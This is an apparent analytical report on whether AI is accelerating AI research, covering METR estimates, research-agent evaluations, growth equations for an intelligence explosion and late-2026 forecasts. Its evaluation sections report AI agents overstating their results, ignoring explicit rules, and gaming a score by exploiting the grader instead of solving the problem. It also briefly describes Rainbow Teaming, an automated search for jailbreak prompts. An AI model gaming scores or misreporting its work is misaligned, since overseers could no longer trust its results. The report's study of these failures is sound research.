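If AI really has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability depends on both its training computation and the efficiency of its algorithms, and researchers mainly improve the algorithms.

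Let a be the usual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and c the growth rate of training computation, so that effective computation grows at a + c. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, efficiency has to grow at

2(a + c) − c = 2a + c,

which is 2 + c/a times its old rate. If training computation had been growing between half as fast as efficiency and equally fast, efficiency must now grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

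Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experimental computation. Without extra computation, making discoveries two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to roughly ten because researchers would use up the easier improvements sooner and need ever more help to maintain the new pace. Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Employing ten times as many researchers would add less, because they would have to spend time coordinating.

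Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times, close to Cotra's estimate. But METR's research gives reason to distrust such reports, and Cotra's calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If discoveries grew with labour to the power of 0.7 instead of its square root, discovering improvements 2.5 times as fast would take only about 3.7 times as much labour; with a power of 0.3, it would take about 21 times as much. If METR is right, the argument is good evidence that researchers have sped up more than total progress has, but it is weak evidence for any particular figure.

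### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI rates its models separately for dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol falls below "High".

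OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* classifies a model as "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The next level, "Critical", applies if AI can do better research than people, or if it has demonstrably cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so these thresholds may have changed.

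A "High" rating also requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. OpenAI says an internal group reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders. A model rated "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, because it could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

The rating therefore measures how much a model helps researchers. It does not show that the model can build its successor alone, or that research is progressing faster. A laboratory where everyone has an excellent engineering assistant may still have to wait for experiments, as Cotra's calculation assumes. Even the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic would be far short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's definition of "Critical".

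### Why Google DeepMind saw no acceleration

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its own capability index had risen at a steady rate. Decrypt reported that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computation and organisational investment, not to AI doing research.

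The 88 per cent figure is consistent with AI saving a lot of time, because someone who spends two minutes directing an agent through a day's programming has still steered the change. The steady index is stronger evidence against acceleration, because it measures the resulting models rather than the amount of work. It also makes the Anthropic result harder to generalise, since a large, well-funded laboratory apparently used AI for most of its code without progressing faster.

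Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, was more optimistic in late November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The two accounts might describe different models or define self-improvement differently. AI can also contribute a great deal to a new model without speeding up progress, if other sources of improvement have slowed. Without a new measurement, the October figures are better evidence than the interview.

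### Shallow and deep improvements

Laboratories can speed up training by removing waste from existing methods or by finding better ones. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that Keller Jordan started in 2024, has produced both kinds of improvement, and anyone can inspect them. Competitors train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. The starting program took 45 minutes, and by early 2025 competitors had reduced this to under three minutes.

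Many of the AI systems' changes were shallow. They tuned learning rates, stored numbers less precisely, installed newer software and wrote faster routines for the chips. These changes can save a lot of time, but they often suit only one machine or model. The savings are also limited, because a program can't calculate faster than the hardware allows.

Muon, a new training algorithm, was a deeper improvement. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each layer of a network with a table of numbers, and a few directions of change usually dominate that table. Any such table M can be written as

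M = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds their sizes. Muon uses approximately UVᵀ instead, which gives all the directions the same size, so the network also learns from those that the usual update nearly ignores. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, later found that Muon could train language models with about half the computation of the standard method. It used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. An idea from a small competition therefore became useful at a laboratory working on a vastly larger scale.

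In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Bingchen Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce this history. They gave an agent one record-holding program and asked it to match the next record. If the old program takes time t₀, the next human record t₁ and the agent's version t, the agent's score is

(t₀ − t)/(t₀ − t₁).

Each agent is scored on the share of the human speed-up it recovers, so an agent that cuts the time from ten minutes to nine, when people had cut it to five, scores 20 per cent. Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than a fifth of the human speed-up on average, and they struggled even when given detailed descriptions of the missing improvements. Those agents are well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. A minute saved by a faster routine also scores the same as a minute saved by a new algorithm, though the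 new algorithm may be much more valuable elsewhere.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a more recent test of whether AI can find a deeper improvement. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

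Two newer models did better without fully solving the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their scores partly measure how well they could reproduce a known idea. Once an idea is in the training data, it no longer tests invention, so successive generations of models are hard to compare on the same task. InnovationEval is still good evidence that a model that can write and run training code can't necessarily find a better training method. But one invention is a very small sample, and most human researchers would probably also fail to produce it on demand.

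### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents on questions where success was much harder to measure. They recruited the researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers and gave the papers' main questions to agents. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars for computation and model use. These researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

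The agents did the engineering themselves, but the researchers clearly rejected both papers and spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. The agents proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterward.

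More resources might not have helped. Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent, although they could see the budget and had instructions to use it. Their automated reviews found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats to their existing findings instead of running new experiments to solve them. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the papers could be.

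The agents recognised many of their faults and still failed to correct them, which makes the result more informative than the rejection of two papers alone. By contrast, in loops that train on a model's own output, the main difficulty is often recognising a bad answer. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early idea. This matters for self-improvement because a better scaffold might force an agent to reconsider its plan, but might not supply the idea it needs.

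The result warrants caution. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues also note that some of them are known for doubting claims of rapid self-improvement, though they recruited collaborators with other views. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and other models or scaffolds might do better. The logs are therefore stronger evidence of how these agents failed than of the limits of current AI.

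### Agents that beat experienced researchers

When Anthropic gave AI agents a research problem with a clear score, the agents did much better than people. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, which may become important if people have to supervise superhuman systems. A weak model labels examples, often incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the stronger model to use its full ability instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

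Suppose the teacher's accuracy is w, and the stronger model would reach s if it learned from correct labels. If it reaches p with the teacher's labels, the method's score is

(p − w)/(s − w).

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for better ways to train a strong "student" model on labels from a weaker "teacher" model. A method scores 0 if the student performs only as well as its teacher, and 1 if it performs as well as it would have after training on correct labels. Two Anthropic researchers had already spent a week improving the best existing methods and reached 0.23. The Claude copies reached 0.97, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

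The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. But people chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different starting point. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Similarly, language models that propose the changes in an evolutionary search tend to return to familiar programs.

The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on programming. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on one of its own commercial models. Some agents also raised their scores without solving the intended problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct and ignored the teacher, while another ran programs to find out which were correct. These methods did not show how to supervise a model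 when no one can check its answers.

This is strong evidence that agents can do original research when each experiment produces a reliable score, but weaker evidence that they can decide which score is worth raising. The agents needed far less calendar time than people partly because many copies could run experiments at once. That advantage would remain even if each copy were only an average researcher.

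### How the results fit together

These results conflict less than they appear to. Much of a laboratory's daily work has a clear measure of success. A faster routine must produce the same output in less time, and a training change must reduce the model's error. Agents can try many such changes while people choose the goals and decide which results to trust. In AIDE² too, engineers designed the tests, and agents found improvements that worked on new tasks. This division of work could double a laboratory's progress even if the agents cannot write a good paper on their own.

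METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Laboratories may therefore be using AI mainly for measurable work and getting models that improve mainly at such work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues expect this to produce faster progress in areas such as efficiency, but not broad self-improvement. They may be right, though METR's evidence gives some reason to doubt it. If many small improvements to training also make models better at judgement, a laboratory could develop models capable of open-ended research without first automating that research.

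This explanation fits two results less well. Cotra estimates a tenfold speed-up of researchers, which is impossible if choosing questions and judging findings used to take more than a tenth of their time and AI does not speed up these tasks. Either AI already helps considerably with judgement at Anthropic, or the speed-up is less than tenfold, or these tasks take less time than the shadow evaluations suggest. The explanation also does not account for Google DeepMind's steady index, because its researchers presumably have as many measurable tasks as Anthropic's.

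Some of the remaining disagreement is due to timing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues published their results in July, while METR's data ran to October and included models not available to the public. Findings about agents' weaknesses can become outdated in months. But newer models also did not fully solve InnovationEval, so the age of the results is not enough reason to dismiss the failures. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on whether agents will soon get much better at this less measurable part of research.

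### Recursive Superintelligence and the choice of questions

The company Recursive Superintelligence is trying to build AI that proposes research ideas, carries them out, judges the results and uses what it learns to choose further ideas, without people specifying the final goal. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, founded it with several other AI researchers, including Tim Rocktäschel, who led open-endedness research at Google DeepMind and helped write the 2024 paper that called open-endedness essential for superhuman AI. The company has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

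Rainbow Teaming, which Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows on a small scale how this can work. It searches for prompts that make a language model behave unsafely and keeps the most effective ones in a MAP-Elites archive, sorted by type of harm and style of attack. One language model alters prompts from the archive, and another judges which version works better. Researchers can then train the target model to resist these attacks, so the search has to find new ones. As POET does with obstacle courses, the system produces problems that suit the current learner and keeps many different kinds.

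Extending this approach to AI research might correct the faults that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues observed. An archive would keep ambitious directions available after an early failure, and a reward for novelty would discourage agents from refining a single weak idea for days. But building the archive requires a way to judge which ideas are worth keeping. Rainbow Teaming can test an attack in seconds, whereas a new training idea may show its value only in a large, expensive model. Muon's small-scale results, for example, could not guarantee its success at a trillion parameters. An open-ended laboratory would therefore need small experiments that predict the results of large ones, and agents able to notice when those predictions are no longer reliable.

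## Growth models of self-improvement, 1985–2026

Naam and Thorstad argued that each gain in AI is harder than the last. Their critics mostly agreed, but replied that the amount of research could grow faster than the difficulty. Economists already had an equation for comparing these two effects, and researchers now use it to ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own development on a fixed number of chips. The answer depends on a ratio that they can try to measure.

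In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed an early model that did not account for research getting harder as it advances. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simple version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, so computers become infinitely fast after four years.

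Rising difficulty need not change this much. The 18-fold rise in the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip works out at about 14 per cent per doubling. If each doubling in Solomonoff's model takes 14 per cent more research than the last, the whole series of doublings takes about 4.7 years instead of four. The research needed would have to at least double each time to prevent the runaway. Real chips also need factories and money, which faster researchers can't replace, so this is a poor forecast. But it shows that whether the runaway happens depends on how fast the difficulty rises.

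### The equation

Current models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is 0.5, they make it only 41 per cent faster, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, so if the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Jones's explanation for the steady growth of real economies was that the number of researchers had kept rising.

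Now suppose that AI can do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of its software, meaning how much work it does per unit of computation, and let C be the computing power available to run it. Doubling A then allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips, so L = C × A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^(1+λ−β),

where k = δC^λ is constant because the number of chips is fixed. The growth rate is now k × A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

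The table shows how A grows from a starting value of 1. With an exponent of 1.1 the solution is A = (1 − kt/10)^(−10), and with 0.9 it is A = (1 + kt/10)^10.

| Time | Exponent 0.9 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/k | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9/k | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10/k | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

The equation must stop being accurate before efficiency becomes infinite. The left-hand column matters more for superintelligence. With an exponent below 1, growth keeps slowing down, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in twice the time it takes with an exponent of 1.1. An exponent below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but still allows very large gains.

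Some papers use r for λ/β, and others use it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 at the threshold but usually differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Below, "returns" means λ/β.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate the returns without knowing λ and β separately. If labour and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for a long time, efficiency's growth rate, δL^λ/A^β, has stayed constant, so L^λ and A^β have grown equally fast. The returns then equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if efficiency doubles twice while labour doubles once, the returns are 2.

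In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied several statistical methods to cases including the chess program Stockfish. Its developers have improved it often since 2013, and gains in its efficiency are easy to define as the reduction in computation needed to play equally well. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast efficiency and research inputs had grown in several areas of software, and concluded that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

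*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) added an estimate of returns based mainly on the computation needed to run a model rather than to train it, because this determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. The paper also collects earlier estimates, including those of Davidson and Tom Houlden and of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

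| Estimate | Data | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

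Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind interpreted the work of Erdil and colleagues as suggestive but inconclusive evidence that returns might be high enough for runaway growth in software. That summary is still fair given the newer estimates.

More data of the same kind may not help much, because it is hard to know what to count as research effort. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Counting only people who work on chess programs leaves out most of the research behind neural networks, while counting every AI researcher includes much that is unrelated to chess. In a new field, a narrow count usually grows much faster than a broad one, so it produces a lower estimate of the returns to research. Erdil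 and colleagues also report that in many cases no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect.

Another problem, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, is that laboratories bought far more chips during the years these estimates cover. Some advances, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computation. The estimates may therefore include progress that researchers could not have made with a fixed number of chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better scaffolds, so the true returns could also be higher than estimated.

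### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if AI took over all the research and the returns stayed at their historical level. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

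In the same model, efficiency becomes infinite only two months later, which is a good reason not to trust its last few steps. Its λ of 1.40 is also strange. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ is meant to measure how much researchers get in each other's way, and Jones's equation normally limits it to 1. If λ is 1 and the returns are unchanged, β is 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. So the ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, but their individual values also affect how soon it does.

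### Copies of a mediocre researcher

The basic equation treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Tadepalli objects that by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks and distinguishes progress in capability, which increases the share of tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which increases the amount of work it does on those tasks per chip. An explosion needs both, because the people who do the remaining tasks eventually limit the pace of research if only efficiency improves, and a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

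Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks, each doubling would put roughly 60 per cent of the remaining work within AI's reach. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computation. On these assumptions, the returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

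When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. That figure depends on the ranges chosen and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also mattered more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

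The capability estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI. The agents that failed at unpublished research questions, for example, still had time left when they stopped. If some research tasks are hard for other reasons, people could still have to do them for years, even as AI time horizons grow.

Such tasks would not necessarily prevent an explosion. Davidson and colleagues studied the same problem in July 2026 with a model that includes both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, research labour and economic output could still grow explosively if automation spreads quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow everything else.

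### Can researchers replace chips?

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips that AI researchers would need for their experiments. If chips are scarce, adding more researchers may achieve little, however capable they are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

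Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let research output R depend on labour L and on computing power for experiments C, with all three equal to 1 at the start. If both inputs have the same weight,

R = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The table shows how R changes when labour grows and computing power does not. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × C, which Cotra assumed when estimating how much AI has sped up researchers.

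| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise, so the feedback loop eventually stalls. But the ceiling can be high. It is 2 here because the two inputs have equal weight. If labour had nine-tenths of the weight, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 10, and a laboratory could speed up a great deal before reaching it.

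AI could plausibly increase research labour by a very large amount. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. If AI matched experts and cost no more to run than it does now, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to research, including what now serves customers, but even a small share would provide a huge increase.

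Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour can replace computing power. But if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the same data suggest that it can't, in which case software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

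More efficient algorithms alone don't solve this. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 20 experiments a month at close to full scale. A better algorithm reduces the computation each experiment needs, but it also lets the laboratory train a more capable model on the same chips. Testing ideas at close to the new full scale takes as much computation as before, so the laboratory can still run only 20 experiments a month.

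The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The Muon training algorithm worked in both tiny and very large models, and researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. Other ideas may work only at large scale, or stop working there. More capable AI might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, which the historical data can't show. The evidence comes from four companies and has led to two opposite answers, so it is too weak to support much confidence either way.

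Laboratories are also unlikely to hold computing power fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a wider loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This could relieve the shortage of computing power, but only as fast as construction and chip manufacturing allow. Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress. Models can make up for this by training on their own output, but mainly on tasks where a computer can check that output.

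### The length of each round

The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. In August 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay, which he calls the generation time, makes infinite growth much harder to reach.

If A starts at 1 and improves continuously according to the equation dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite at time 1. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each take one unit of time, with A² added at the end of each round, A is only 2 at time 1. It then goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of rounds, and would be even if a stronger feedback effect made the steps bigger.

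To become infinite by a fixed date, A has to go through infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. Rounds that last ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on take one unit of time altogether. Rounds that last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, A becomes infinite by the date even if it gains only the same fixed amount in every round.

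Rounds are very unlikely to keep shrinking like this. An agent can revise its scaffold in seconds, but a major training run can take three months or more, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Fast loops can continue between rounds of the slow ones, but a scaffold around an unchanged model probably stops improving early. Ord therefore expects that any explosion would first speed up as AI shortens the rounds, then grow exponentially at a fast rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off at some limit.

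This also affects the 17-month calculation, in which the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about 16 days, much less time than a major training run. To keep that pace, the laboratory would have to get several doublings from each new model, or get most of its gains from changes that don't require a new model.

Ord's result limits how an explosion can end, but it doesn't limit how much progress can happen before then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes growth to infinity from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up progress with no additional people or chips. Superintelligence does not require either one. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

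It would also be hard to tell from early data which kind of growth was under way. Suppose an AI's ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If that pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. But someone applying the equation to those three months might conclude that ability was heading for infinity.

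### Efficiency is not intelligence

The equation is easy to apply because A measures efficiency, so users don't have to put a number on intelligence. But it describes a rapidly growing population of automated researchers who are no more intelligent than the first. Ord calls this a labour explosion and suggests it may be a lower limit on what could happen, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

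This is reasonable if a large enough workforce of human-level researchers can work out how to build something better, which is not certain. With unlimited computing power, models might become perfect at tasks whose answers a computer can check and still be worse than people at work that can't be scored automatically.

A measure can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose A is the average time that a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, A becomes infinite, although the system's accuracy has only risen from nearly 100 per cent to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon behaves similarly, so an infinite horizon would mean only that AI could reliably do the kinds of tasks METR tests, however long they were.

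### Forecasts in late 2026

The most prominent forecasts of an early explosion come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

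These dates have moved a lot. The chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows that the group's forecasts for AI that beats top experts got later during 2025, then moved sharply earlier, to between September 2027 and September 2028. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little in August. At that point Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

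The November change came mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, the median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, most of which extended recent trends, gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

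The forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds in public and for reporting results from several methods. But the methods are less independent than they look, since at least two use figures from Anthropic. The figure of 1.7 is also very uncertain. With a total speed-up of 1.3, which METR thought possible, the same calculation gives only about 1.24. A model matched to 1.24 would give a much less urgent forecast.

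Some experts are much less convinced. In September, Naam restated the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, Ege Erdil, who helped to estimate the returns for chess and now works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's middle estimate for full automation was 2040.

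Patel notes that both men thought a 20 per cent chance within about two years was high enough to need a serious plan. In the debate, Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems have a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, but learn to use both more efficiently. Each improvement helps produce the next, and this feedback could continue through many factors of ten, which might produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years.

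Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the whole research process first, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly as progress accelerated. Historical estimates of returns can't settle whether he is right, because laboratories kept buying chips throughout the years the estimates cover, and nobody has yet seen what AI researchers could achieve without more chips.
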